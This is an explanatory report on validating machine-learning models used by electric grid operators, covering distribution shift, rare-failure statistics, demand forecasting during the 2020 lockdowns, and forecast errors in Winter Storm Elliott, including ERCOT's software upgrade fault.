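# Validating machine learning in electric grid operations against distribution shift and rare failures

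## How grids are run, where machine learning is used, and what a test must show

In machine learning, a computer fits a statistical model to past data and then applies it to new cases. Grid operators, which balance electricity supply and demand and keep the transmission network within its limits, use it mainly to forecast. Utilities, which own much of the equipment and deliver power to customers, also use it to look for equipment that may soon fail. Both have to decide when a model is good enough to rely on, which is hard because the events that matter most to them are rare. A blackout, a failed transformer or a week of record cold may appear only a few times in decades of records, and the next one may differ from all the earlier ones.

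### Balancing supply and demand

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so generators must produce at every moment what customers consume, plus what the network loses as heat. Batteries and reservoirs help, but they count as customers in this balance while they fill and as generators while they empty.

Grid frequency shows how closely supply matches demand. In North America, large generators turn in step to produce alternating current at 60 cycles per second; most of the world uses 50. When demand exceeds supply, the generators lose some rotational energy and slow down, and the frequency falls across the connected network. Generators cannot run safely far from their normal speed and will disconnect to prevent damage, which worsens the shortage. Automatic devices therefore cut off blocks of customers before the frequency falls that far.

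The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electric load, serves more than 27 million customers and handles about 1,250 generating units with 142.6 gigawatts of installed capacity, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025).

The operators in a control room see this system only through instruments. Substations send measurements every few seconds, but some sensors are noisy, some fail, and many points on the network have none. A program called a state estimator fills the gaps. It looks for the voltages, in size and timing, that best fit the available measurements and the physics of the network, and uses them to calculate the flow on every line. Operators also watch alarms, weather reports and demand forecasts. They can raise or lower the output of generators, call on reserves, switch lines in or out, postpone maintenance and,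 as a last resort, order utilities to disconnect customers. Much of the routine work relies on optimal power flow, which calculates the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand within the network's physical limits.

### The N-1 rule and the time scales of control

Operators keep the network below those limits because, under the N-1 rule, it must survive the loss of any single major component, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Suppose two identical lines, each able to carry 500 megawatts, link a group of power plants to a city. If they carried 1,000 megawatts between them and one failed, its power would move to the other almost at once and load it to twice its rating. The operator therefore holds the total to about 500 megawatts, or somewhat more if the surviving line can bear a short overload, which leaves roughly half the capacity unused on an ordinary day.

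Software repeats this check every few minutes for a long list of possible losses, and operators act on the results before anything has failed. After a real loss, they have to adjust the system, typically within about half an hour, so that it could survive another. The rule covers one loss at a time, but an ice storm or a wildfire can disable several components at once. A network with 10,000 components has 10,000 possible single losses and nearly 50 million possible pairs, so operators examine only selected combinations.

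Grid decisions are made on timescales from fractions of a second to decades, according to AI for Climate Action's *Situational Awareness* (2026), lecture slides from a university course on machine learning for power systems. Protective relays act fastest, detecting a fault and disconnecting the affected equipment within a fraction of a second. Remedial action schemes are almost as fast. These automatic systems take preset actions, such as tripping a generator, when specified grid conditions occur.

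| Time scale | What happens on the grid | Where machine learning can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Under a second | Relays isolate faults; remedial action schemes take preset actions | Fault detection |
| Seconds | Generators adjust automatically to hold frequency; alarms reach the control room | Sorting and forecasting alarms |
| Minutes | Software resets generator outputs and simulates losses; operators intervene | Short-range forecasts, quick estimates of stability, advice on overloaded lines |
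| Hours to a day ahead | Operators schedule generators, many of which need hours to start, and set reserves | Forecasts of demand, wind and solar output |
| Weeks to years | Utilities inspect, repair and replace equipment and build lines | Failure prediction, analysis of inspection images |

The sooner a model's output takes effect, the less a person can do about its mistakes. Forecasters can revise a poor day-ahead forecast several times before the hour it covers, and operators hold reserves to cover the remaining error. A relay opens a circuit breaker too quickly for anyone to review the action first.

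### Where machine learning is in use

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces mandatory reliability standards, surveyed the industry about its use of machine learning in November 2024 and received 47 responses. Of the respondents, 38% (about 18) reported using machine learning to predict future events, and 11% (about five) to predict equipment failures. Demand forecasting was the most advanced use. The survey is now two years old, and it was small. Even if the 47 respondents had been a random sample, the margin of error on the 38% would be about 14 percentage points either way.

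Newer figures are higher. Deloitte surveyed one executive at each of 60 investor-owned US utilities in April 2026. All 60 utilities were piloting or deploying what the survey called traditional AI, which includes optimization algorithms as well as machine learning. Utilities have run optimization software for decades, so the 100% figure is little evidence that they use machine learning. The results by task are more informative. Depending on the task, 35% to 52% of respondents had deployed AI in infrastructure maintenance, and 32% to 37% in planning and design. A survey in L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out* found that 62% of utilities use AI to forecast demand and 53% use it for predictive maintenance and asset monitoring.

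NERC's 11% and these later numbers are weak evidence of a steep rise in adoption, because the surveys put different questions to different samples and consultancies that advise on adoption have some interest in showing rapid uptake. The International Energy Agency is more reserved in its 2026 report, which found that the energy sector as a whole does not yet take full advantage of AI, mainly because of a shortage of digital skills and data, according to IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Energy companies also told the agency that cybersecurity concerns and weak policy support held them back, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

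Sources agree more on which tasks come first. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, surveyed 109 participants in 26 countries in late 2022 and early 2023, 58 of them system operators. CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* selects five uses for their maturity and the sector's interest in them: forecasting renewable output, assessing whether the grid would stay stable after a disturbance, managing alarms, inspecting equipment from images, and relieving congested lines. ERCOT listed only two machine-learning tools in use in August 2025. One forecast the charge of batteries and the consumption of large flexible loads, and the other detected anomalies in market prices. Verdantix's *Market Insight*, a market analyst's study, finds that adoption is growing in forecasting, equipment analysis and planning but remains limited in autonomous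 real-time control. NERC likewise holds that such tools should support human operators, not replace them.

So most models now in service inform a person who can disregard them. This lowers the stakes of a single error, but the person may still lack good grounds to trust the model when it matters.

### What a held-out test assumes

The usual way to test a model is to withhold some of the data from it. In the procedure that AI for Climate Action sets out, the modeler fits candidate models to one part of the data, compares them on a second part, and leaves a third part, the test set, unused until the choice is final. Otherwise, the modeler would be evaluating the chosen model on the same data used to choose it. According to the slides, machine-learning researchers are very bad at keeping to this procedure.

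Even a scrupulous held-out test rests on an assumption: the hidden cases, and the cases the model will meet in use, come from the same source as the training data and in the same proportions. A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use is a distribution shift. Write x for the model's inputs, such as temperature and time of day, and y for the outcome, such as demand or a failure. The joint probability p(x, y) gives the frequency of each combination, and it splits in two ways:

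p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

Here p(y | x) is the probability of an outcome given the inputs, and p(x | y) is the probability of the inputs given the outcome. The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. For example, a heat wave may bring temperatures above any in the training data, while customers respond to heat as they always have. The model can still fail because it must extrapolate their response to temperatures it was not trained on. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, trace covariate shift to faulty sensors and software, to conditions beyond those the designers expected, and to biased sampling where some data would be too expensive or too dangerous to collect. The last cause applies well to the grid, since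 utilities will not cause blackouts to collect training data.

In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. As a fleet of transformers ages, failures may become twice as common, although a failing transformer gives off the same gases and heat as before. A model fitted to the younger fleet will then underestimate the probability of failure.

Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), so the same inputs lead to different outcomes. For example, a model might predict the flow on a line from the output of generators and the demand in each town. When the operator takes a neighboring line out of service, the same generation and demand produce a different flow. In *Power Grid Behavioral Patterns and Risks of Generalization in Applied Machine Learning*, Li, Drgona and colleagues (2023) examined real operating data and found that network layout, demand and generation all vary over time.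 They warn that models that ignore such patterns can give infeasible or meaningless predictions on new inputs.

The line-outage case also shows that the kind of shift depends partly on which inputs the modeler chooses. If the inputs include the list of lines in service, the relation between inputs and flow stays the same, and an unfamiliar layout is a covariate shift. Without that list, the same outage is a concept shift and cannot be detected from the inputs.

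Covariate shift is easier to detect than concept shift because a program can compare today's inputs with the training data and raise a warning before any harm is done. Concept shift may become visible only when outcomes arrive. Operators can check a demand forecast against true demand within the hour, but with a model that predicts transformer failures, they may wait months for a single failure and years for enough of them to tell bad luck from a broken model.

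### Validation, certification and monitoring

Before a model is used, the developer or the utility validates it by testing whether it does its job under the conditions it is likely to encounter. In certification, an outside party with recognized authority examines the evidence about the model and attests that it meets a stated standard. Once the model is in service, monitoring checks whether the conditions assumed in the tests still hold.

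Hodge and colleagues, who write about autonomous vehicles and robots, not grids, describe how these activities fit together where a failure can hurt people. Testers independent of the development team probe the limits of the model's performance. Their results go into a safety case, a structured, documented argument that the system is acceptably safe in a defined range of conditions. Someone must approve the safety case before deployment. After that, the system keeps checking whether it meets its requirements and logs any violation that would invalidate the argument. A plan written in advance sets out the response to each warning. Independent testing is not the same as certification, since the testers may work for the same company as the developers.

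CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, provides a small example of validation on a grid. A project team used 5.8 million synthetic alarms to develop models that help control rooms cope with floods of alarms, then tested the models on real alarm data from the Australian Energy Market Operator. Synthetic data can include as many unusual situations as the team chooses to generate, but a model may learn quirks of how the data was generated, and only a test on real alarms could show whether it had.

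Monitoring currently appears to be the weakest area. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use, and cites an expert's view that most utilities would be unable to retrace what an AI system did, what information it used, and why. A utility that cannot retrace these steps will struggle to learn from a miss. Outside scrutiny has begun in at least one state. New York's Public Service Commission will require utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year (The News International, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*, 2026).

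### Why accuracy misleads when failures are rare

Monitoring or certifying a model requires a measure of success, and accuracy, the most familiar one, is nearly useless for rare events. For example, a model might predict each morning whether a given power line will fail that day. The unit of data is the line-day, one line observed for one day, and 274 lines watched for a year supply about 100,000 of them. If ten of those line-days end in a failure, the base rate, meaning how often the event occurs, is 1 in 10,000.

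Suppose the model has a recall of 90%, so it catches nine of the ten real failures, and a false-positive rate of 1%, so it raises an alarm on one in every hundred line-days without a failure. These rates give the following counts.

| | Failure | No failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | about 1,000 | about 1,009 |
| No alarm | 1 | about 98,990 | about 98,991 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

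Precision, the share of alarms that are real events, is 9 in 1,009, or about 0.9%. A crew sent out after every alarm would find nothing wrong more than 99 times in 100.

Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, is about 99.0%. A model that never raised an alarm would miss every failure but still be right on 99,990 of the 100,000 line-days, giving it a higher accuracy of 99.99%. Accuracy is therefore almost useless to a buyer judging a rare-event model.

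The general formula makes clear what drives the result. With recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate b,

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

When b is very small, the false alarms in the second term far outnumber the real ones. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%. To make half the alarms real, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.009%, more than a hundredfold. Precision depends just as much on the base rate, so label shift can change a model's usefulness even if the model does not change. If failures become twice as common, precision roughly doubles, to 1.8%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, a study that tests the model on equal numbers of failures and normal days will report a precision near 99%, compared with 0.9% at the original base rate.

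The model can still be useful despite its low precision. A line with an alarm is about 90 times as likely to fail as a line picked at random, and inspecting about 1% of line-days would catch nine failures in ten. Whether the false alarms are acceptable depends on how much harm each one does compared with a missed failure. A thousand may be acceptable if each prompts only a quick look at a camera image, but would not be if each disconnected a line needlessly.

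The recall figure is also uncertain because it rests on only ten failures. If a model catches nine of them, the standard 95% confidence interval for its true recall runs from about 56% to nearly 100%, and the 99,990 line-days without a failure do not narrow that range.

### The rule of three

Sometimes a test produces no failures at all, and the tester wants to know how much comfort to take from that. Suppose each trial has the same unknown probability p of failure and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest p that the clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence. For small p the solution is close to

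p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. To show that it lies below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, and a single failure along the way raises the requirement to about 47,000.

What counts as a trial depends on the claim. If the claim is that a fault detector misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 real faults, each trial is a real fault, and hours without a fault do not count. A utility that records 100 suitable faults a year would need 300 years to collect 30,000. Simulation can produce that many in far less time, but the bound applies to simulated faults, and whether it also holds in the field depends on how closely the simulator matches the network.

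The bound also depends on whether the trials are independent, and weather, shared equipment designs and the network itself tie grid events together. Suppose a utility collects 30,000 clean line-days by watching 100 lines for 300 days. If the lines behaved independently, the bound would be 1 in 10,000. If each day's weather instead determined the outcome for all 100 lines together, the utility would have only 300 independent trials, and the bound would be 1 in 100. The true figure lies between the two, probably closer to 1 in 100 during storms, when most of the danger arises. Dependence also weakens the N-1 rule, which offers the least protection when losses come in groups.

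Distribution shift weakens the bound, however many trials are run. Suppose a model always fails in severe icing and never fails otherwise, and such icing affects 1 trial in 100,000 during the test period. The model has about a 74% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. If it does, the tester reports a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, which is correct for that period. If icing later affects 1 trial in 1,000, the model will fail at that rate, ten times the reported limit. Retraining on newer data may help the model handle icing, but it produces a different model, to which the 30,000 failure-free trials no longer strictly apply.

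## Demand forecasting during the 2020 lockdowns and the growth of data centres

The lockdowns of spring 2020 caused a clear concept shift in demand forecasting. Governments closed businesses and told people to stay at home, and within days electricity use no longer matched its earlier levels for the same weather and day of the week. Several research teams measured the resulting forecast errors and tested ways to reduce them.

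### How a day-ahead forecast works

Each day, forecasters estimate demand for every hour or half-hour of the next day, and operators use the result to decide which generators to start. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, describe the type of model that EDF, the main French electricity provider, relies on. It is a generalized additive model, which adds up separate effects, some of them smooth curves fitted to past data:

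demand = day-of-week level + f₁(time of year) + f₂(temperature) + … + a · (demand yesterday) + b · (demand a week ago) + error

The coefficient a differs by day of the week, because demand usually jumps from Sunday to Monday but hardly changes from Tuesday to Wednesday. The researchers fitted 48 such models, one for each half-hour of the day, to French data from January 2012 to August 2019.

Forecasters usually score demand forecasting models by mean absolute percentage error, the average size of the errors as a percentage of actual demand. French models normally have an error of about 1%, but in the first few weeks of lockdown it was around 5%, and experts had to correct the forecasts by hand.

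The temperature and date inputs for late March 2020 resembled those of earlier years, but demand was much lower, and its daily pattern came to look like a Saturday's on every day of the week. Only the recent-demand inputs reflected the change, and their coefficients were wrong for it. For example, the model still added the usual Monday increase, although offices and shops were closed.

### Repairing the French forecasts

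Obst and colleagues compared several ways to adapt the model. One uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking quantities that change over time through noisy observations. It keeps the fitted curves but multiplies each by a coefficient, and corrects the coefficients after every new observation:

new coefficients = old coefficients + gain × (actual demand − forecast)

The gain is large when uncertainty in the coefficients is large relative to the random noise in demand. The researchers also tried a version with a "break" that sharply raised this uncertainty at the start of the lockdown, so that the next few observations would change the coefficients substantially.

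Fine-tuning adjusts the whole model, including the shapes of the curves. It starts from the pre-lockdown coefficients and takes 50 to 100 small steps toward a better fit to the new data. Both methods need some days of lockdown data before they can help, so the researchers also used data from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier. They fine-tuned a similar model on Italian demand, recorded how its coefficients changed, scaled the changes to the size of French demand and added them to the French model.

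| Method | Sept. 1, 2019 – Mar. 15, 2020 | Mar. 16 – Apr. 15, 2020 | Apr. 16 – June 7, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter, no break | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter with break | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuning | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Transfer from Italy | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Transfer from Italy, then fine-tuning | – | 2.81% | 1.72% |
| Weighted combination of all models | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

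The Italian data helped most at the beginning. On the first two days, the transferred model's root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 1,984 megawatts, compared with 2,674 for the Kalman filter with a break and 3,005 for the model with no adaptation. Italian demand then recovered faster than French demand, and by the second period the transferred model had about twice the error of the unadapted model.

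The combination gave more weight to models that had recently been accurate. One model treated every day as a Saturday. It performed poorly on its own, with an error of 6.09% in the first month, but its forecasts were too low while most of the others were too high, and including it cut the combined error from 3.01% to 2.54%.

These results are probably somewhat better than a utility could have achieved at the time. Obst and colleagues used observed temperatures, whereas a utility would have had only forecasts, and they gave the Kalman filter the date of the break. Even with these advantages, the best method's error in the first month was twice its pre-lockdown level.

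### Where retraining did not help

Updating models on new data worked less well elsewhere. Ruan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems*, tested a neural network on New York City demand. Its error rose from 3.10% before March 21, 2020 to 8.63% between then and the end of June, and was 8.73% after fine-tuning on new observations. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an error of 8.20% with or without the update.

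Chen, Yang and Zhang (2020), in *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, retrained a neural network on data from mid-February to the end of April and tested it on the first half of May in 12 regions of the United States and Europe. In seven of them, the retrained network did worse than one trained only on 2018 and 2019. In Boston, its error was 15.26%, compared with 6.55% for the older network, and was much larger in the second test week than in the first. This suggests that the retrained network had overfitted to a few weeks of data. Adaptation may have worked better for the French model because it had far fewer coefficients to adjust, started from values that had worked for years and updated throughout the test.

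Both teams got better results by adding data on how much people traveled. Apple and Google were publishing these figures daily, and they tracked changes in electricity use that the calendar and the weather did not. A simple correction based on mobility data reduced the New York network's error to 5.25%. Chen and colleagues trained networks for several regions together, with mobility as an input, and reached errors between 1.59% and 5.24%. As with the list of lines in service in the earlier example, the extra input turns part of a concept shift into a covariate shift. Forecasters still have to identify the missing input, and in February 2020 few had any reason to think of phone-location data.

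### The disagreement over California

Two papers from 2020 reached opposite conclusions about whether the demand forecasts used by grid operators in California had become less accurate. Chen and colleagues examined the state grid operator's published day-ahead forecasts for randomly selected days in April and found that over-forecasting had grown from 1.28% in 2019 to 5.39% in 2020, even though the operator had been adjusting its method for a month. Agdas and Barooah (2020), in *The COVID-19 pandemics impact on U.S. electricity demand and supply*, used federal data for January to April and found that the mean error was considerably smaller in 2020 than in 2019.

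Differences in method could explain this. Agdas and Barooah averaged the hourly errors within each day, so an over-forecast at noon and an under-forecast in the evening partly cancel. They also looked at a longer period, most of it before the lockdown, while Chen and colleagues' result depends on which April days they sampled. Agdas and Barooah considered 2019, the baseline year, an outlier with much larger errors than 2018, and left California out of the rest of their error analysis for that reason. The 1.28% that Chen and colleagues report for April 2019 does not look like an outlier, so the two sets of results may differ as much for 2019 as for 2020.

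It is still more plausible that over-forecasting increased in April 2020. Ruan and colleagues estimated that California's peak demand that month was 9.28% lower than it would have been without the pandemic, and a forecaster who only partly allowed for such a drop would have predicted too much demand. It is uncertain how much worse the forecasts became. Agdas and Barooah found larger errors in Florida and New York after the stay-at-home orders. New York's errors had returned to their earlier level by May, but Florida's had not.

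### The post-COVID forecasting competition

All these tests used events whose outcomes the researchers already knew. A competition on IEEE DataPort, a data platform run by an engineering association, came closer to real working conditions. Entrants forecast hourly demand in an undisclosed city where demand averaged 1.1 gigawatts. Each day they received data up to 8 a.m. and submitted forecasts for each hour of the next day, 16 to 40 hours ahead. The test ran for 30 days, from January 18 to February 16, 2021, and the organizers ranked entries by mean absolute error in megawatts. Entrants had demand and weather data from March 2017 onward, but the rules barred outside data, so they could not use mobility figures.

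The winners, de Vilmarest and Goude, had also co-written the French study. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (2021) describes how they applied the Kalman filter to four kinds of model. They use "state-space model" to mean one whose coefficients drift over time and have to be estimated from the observations. They let only the last layer of the neural network change. The table gives the mean absolute error over the test period for three of the settings they tried.

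| Model | Not updated after Jan. 1, 2020 | One large change allowed in March 2020, then constant coefficients assumed | Steady change allowed throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past demand only | 14.6 MW | 27.9 MW | 14.3 MW |
| Linear regression | 22.8 MW | 14.4 MW | 11.2 MW |
| Additive model | 22.7 MW | 28.4 MW | 12.4 MW |
| Neural network | 16.7 MW | 35.4 MW | 12.4 MW |

The middle setting was among the best in the French study, which tested it immediately after the break. Ten months later, it was worse than no update for three of the four models, probably because it gave the spring 2020 lockdown as much weight as the most recent weeks. A combination of all the adapted models had an error of 10.9 megawatts, and the winning entry had an error of 10.84, about 1% of average demand.

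The organizers' significance tests found no significant difference among the top three entries. Ziel (2021), in *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting*, came third with a different approach. Ziel fitted each type of model to several stretches of recent history, from 28 days to about three years, and used an algorithm to weight the results by past performance. The short windows reflect recent habits, and the long ones contain enough years to capture seasons. Adding neural networks and boosted decision trees did not improve the combination.

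### The cost of adapting quickly

A forecasting model that adapts quickly to lasting changes in demand also reacts more strongly to temporary ones. Suppose a model adjusts its demand estimate each day by a fixed fraction of the latest error, and demand falls permanently by 10%. If the fraction is one half, the error shrinks to 1.25% after three days. If it is one tenth, this takes 20 days. But if recorded demand falls by 10% for only one day, because of a local holiday or a faulty meter, the faster model's next forecast will be 5% too low, compared with 1% for the slower model.

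During the competition, de Vilmarest and Goude lowered their forecast for February 5, by about 3.8% at midday. Demand in the undisclosed city had departed from its usual pattern on that date in each of the three previous years, possibly because of a holiday. A week later they also had to edit the recorded demand for February 5, because their models used demand from seven days earlier as an input and would have carried the anomaly into the February 12 forecast.

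People can overreact in the same way. The winners changed their procedure repeatedly during the 30 days, once relying on a single model because it had been the best over the previous week. They later calculated that their first version, unchanged, would have scored 10.51 megawatts instead of 10.84, even though two of its 18 models had a bug. The winners were mostly responding to a few days of scores, whereas the French experts who corrected forecasts by hand in March 2020 had information that the model lacked.

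### Detecting drift and deciding when to retrain

Forecasters can update a model on a fixed schedule or wait for evidence of drift, a distribution shift that develops over time. In *DA-LSTM*, Bayram, Aupke and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches on data from nine Swedish households, using a neural network that forecast consumption an hour ahead.

Their detector estimates how the day's consumption readings are distributed and compares the result with the distribution for all earlier days. The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

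JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as they separate. The detector then checks how unusual the new value is among past values. If the probability of one at least as large falls below a chosen level, it triggers retraining.

Lowering that level reduces false alarms but lets more real changes go undetected. At 0.07, a household whose habits never changed would set off a false alarm about once every two weeks, and at 0.15 about once a week. Bayram and colleagues could not count false alarms or missed changes, because nobody knows when a household's habits actually changed, so they judged the detector by the forecasts that followed. The average error was 8.00% without updates. Retraining on alarms reduced it to 7.36% at the 0.07 level and 6.04% at 0.15, and daily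 updates reduced it to 4.39%.

The argument for updating models only after an alarm was that it cost less. Over test periods of about two months, updating all nine models daily cost roughly €212 in rented computing, against €76 for updating after alarms at the 0.15 level. That difference would be decisive for a utility with a separate model for each of a million customers, but a grid operator with one model for a whole region would hardly notice it. The operator has better reasons for caution, because each update produces a model that nobody has tested and may build a day of bad data into it.

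A detector that monitors only consumption also cannot identify why consumption changed. A cold spell can trigger it even if customers respond to cold as they did before. Forecast errors are more direct evidence of concept shift, and Bayram and colleagues cite an earlier method that tracks the spread of these errors over the past week. Extreme weather can also inflate the errors, so with either kind of alarm, someone still has to find the cause before deciding whether to change the model.

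### Rooftop solar and data centers

The lockdowns ended, but two other changes in electricity use are still under way. Rooftop solar panels supply part of a building's consumption directly, and the grid operator sees only the remainder:

demand on the grid = consumption − solar capacity × output per unit of capacity

Suppose a region has 1,000 megawatts of rooftop panels, which produce 600 megawatts at noon on a clear day. If owners add another 300 megawatts of panels over the next year, the same sunshine will reduce midday demand by a further 180 megawatts. A model that has the weather as an input but not the installed capacity will forecast demand 180 megawatts too high, and the error will grow as owners add more panels.

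*SolarBoost* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) models this growth explicitly, though it forecasts solar output rather than demand. The model divides a region into small areas and estimates an effective capacity for each, which changes gradually. A second component predicts output per unit of capacity from the weather, and this relation can stay the same while capacity grows. The model has been in service since October 2024 in a province of eastern China with 37 gigawatts of rooftop and other small-scale solar, and its operators retrain it every week. Its developers report that average forecast error fell from 4.3% to 3.7% compared with earlier methods. The utility has meters that record solar output separately, and it receives official capacity figures every month. Where a meter records only the difference between consumption and solar output, forecasters have to estimate both.

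A data center can add a large block of demand at once, whereas solar capacity grows through many small installations. In a city the size of the one in the competition, a new 100-megawatt data center at full power would raise average demand by about 9%, about as much as California's peak demand fell in April 2020. An adaptive model would adjust within days or weeks, but to predict demand accurately in the first days, the forecaster needs to know the connection date and expected consumption in advance.

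It is often uncertain when a planned data center will connect to the grid, or whether it will connect at all. NERC has warned that connection delays complicate demand forecasting, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*. IANS's *AI-driven data centres make power demand prediction harder* (2026) reports a Capgemini survey of more than 600 senior electricity executives, 67% of whom said that "phantom" requests for data-center connections had made demand harder to predict. The survey put the share of requests that never materialize at 19%, and 77% of the executives reported difficulty forecasting demand. These are opinions gathered by a consultancy that advises the industry, and they mostly concern planning years ahead. They are much weaker evidence than the measured errors of 2020, and do not show how far data centers have worsened day-ahead forecasts.

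Utilities that overestimate long-term demand build plants and lines that customers pay for but do not need, and those that underestimate it risk shortages. In September 2026 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to improve demand forecasting. *Better Load Forecasting Essential to Meeting Data Center Demand, Protecting Ratepayers* (2026), a statement from EPSA, a trade association of power suppliers, welcomed the bill as a protection against unnecessary costs. Two months later NERC and PJM Interconnection, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, sent federal regulators separate proposals on data centers and other large computing loads, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026).

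## Demand forecasting in the winter storms of 2022 and 2026

A winter storm can change demand within hours, too fast for the adaptive methods that helped during the lockdowns, which need at least a few days of new data. Two recent storms caused unusually large forecast errors at US grid operators. Demand rose far above the forecasts during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022 and stayed well below them during Winter Storm Fern in January 2026.

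### Winter Storm Elliott

Winter Storm Elliott brought Arctic air to much of the United States just before Christmas 2022. S&P Global (2023) collected forecast errors from several grid operators, including the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) and the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which cover much of the central United States. The table combines these errors with PJM's figures from its *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023). A negative error means the forecast was too low.

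| Grid operator | Date | Forecast peak | Actual peak | Error as a share of actual demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | Dec. 23 | 126,968 MW | 136,010 MW | −6.6% |
| PJM | Dec. 24 | 121,723 MW | 131,113 MW | −7.2% |
| MISO | Dec. 23 | 100,033 MW | 105,916 MW | −5.6% |
| SPP | Dec. 22 | – | 47,157 MW | about −9% |
| ERCOT | Dec. 22 | 67,775 MW | 73,658 MW | −8.0% |
| ERCOT | Dec. 23 | about 71,000 MW | 73,910 MW | about −4% |

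Grid operators usually aim for forecast errors of no more than 3%. MISO's demand forecast for December 23 and ERCOT's for December 22 happened to be off by the same amount, 5,883 megawatts. SPP gave S&P Global its error only as a percentage. If SPP calculated that percentage relative to its forecast, the error was 8.3% of actual demand.

Published figures for PJM's December 23 peak differ. S&P Global reported roughly 140,500 megawatts, which is inconsistent with the 8% forecast error in the same article, and a table in PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) lists 128,600. The event report's figure of 136,010 is the most credible because PJM published hourly readings with it, including one of 133,096 megawatts late that evening. The 136,010 figure also includes the demand that customers cut that day at PJM's request.

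### Extreme cold on a holiday weekend

PJM buys weather forecasts from three companies, feeds them into a set of demand models trained on three years of data, and combines the results. Staff then adjust the combined forecast by hand. For December 23 they raised it from 124,600 to about 127,000 megawatts, which closed only about a fifth of the gap between the forecast and actual demand.

The models were trained on data from mid-2019 to mid-2022, which included no cold as severe as Elliott's, so they had to extrapolate under covariate shift. Temperatures in some areas fell by 29°F in 12 hours, according to S&P Global, compared with a previous PJM record of 22°F in 2014. The storm also fell on a holiday weekend, and Christmas Eve had last been a Saturday in 2016, before the training period. The lowest demand on December 24 exceeded the peak for that date in each of the previous ten years.

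Past experience with holidays made the error harder to notice. PJM's forecasts for the Christmas period had more often been too high than too low, and its forecasters had changed their procedures in recent years to correct for that. When demand came in below the forecast on the morning of December 23, they concluded that the holiday was reducing demand and would do so again the next day. But the cold front was still crossing the region, and demand rose all day as it advanced. The forecast for December 24 was 9,390 megawatts too low.

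MISO similarly said that its historical data for December contained no day close to the temperatures expected on December 23. SPP also lacked data on such extreme wind chill, and thought that expected snow and ice, which did not arrive, might have lowered its models' forecasts. New England's grid operator forecast its Christmas Eve peak almost exactly. It told S&P Global that its region relies less on electric heating and that temperatures there may have been closer to normal, so its models had more relevant historical data. This is consistent with missing data having caused much of the error elsewhere, although New England's forecasts for off-peak hours were less accurate.

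### ERCOT's software upgrade

ERCOT also had a software problem. It runs its own demand models on software from Itron and keeps a backup forecast from General Electric (GE). On December 6, 2022, it put a new version of the Itron software into service, with features intended to improve forecasts in extreme weather. The new version also changed how holidays were handled, which caused ERCOT's models to count the usual holiday drop in demand twice. If a holiday normally lowers demand by 3,000 megawatts, a model with this fault forecasts 3,000 megawatts too little. There was no major holiday in the first two weeks after the upgrade, so comparing forecasts with actual demand during that time could not have exposed the fault.

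ERCOT's staff discovered the double counting in the days before the storm, because the forecasts for December 23 and 24 were obviously too low. They switched to backup models, which also forecast too little demand. ERCOT (2023) described the backup models as less sophisticated than its own but still the better choice while the error lasted. Calvin Opheim, an ERCOT forecaster, said that the backup GE models could use only one weather provider and made larger errors than working Itron-based models would have.

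On December 20, ERCOT forecast 47,961 megawatts of demand for the peak hour on Christmas morning, 21% below the actual 60,870. By December 22, it had raised its forecast to 56,804. Part of that increase probably came from newer weather forecasts and part from the change of models.

Itron's director of forecasting, Frank Monforte, denied to S&P Global that there was any issue with the software. Itron's understanding was that ERCOT chose to use other forecasts because it had not had time to test the enhancements thoroughly. GE also defended its product and said it was helping ERCOT make sure its components were properly configured.

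The accounts of ERCOT and Itron are compatible on the main point, that new software can work as its maker intended and still produce a wrong forecast when a customer combines it with existing models. ERCOT's decision to include holidays and other unusual conditions in its tests of future upgrades supports Itron's complaint about testing. A test on ordinary December weekdays would have missed the fault, however many days it covered. The later discussion of reliability standards covers the rules on who must test and approve such changes.

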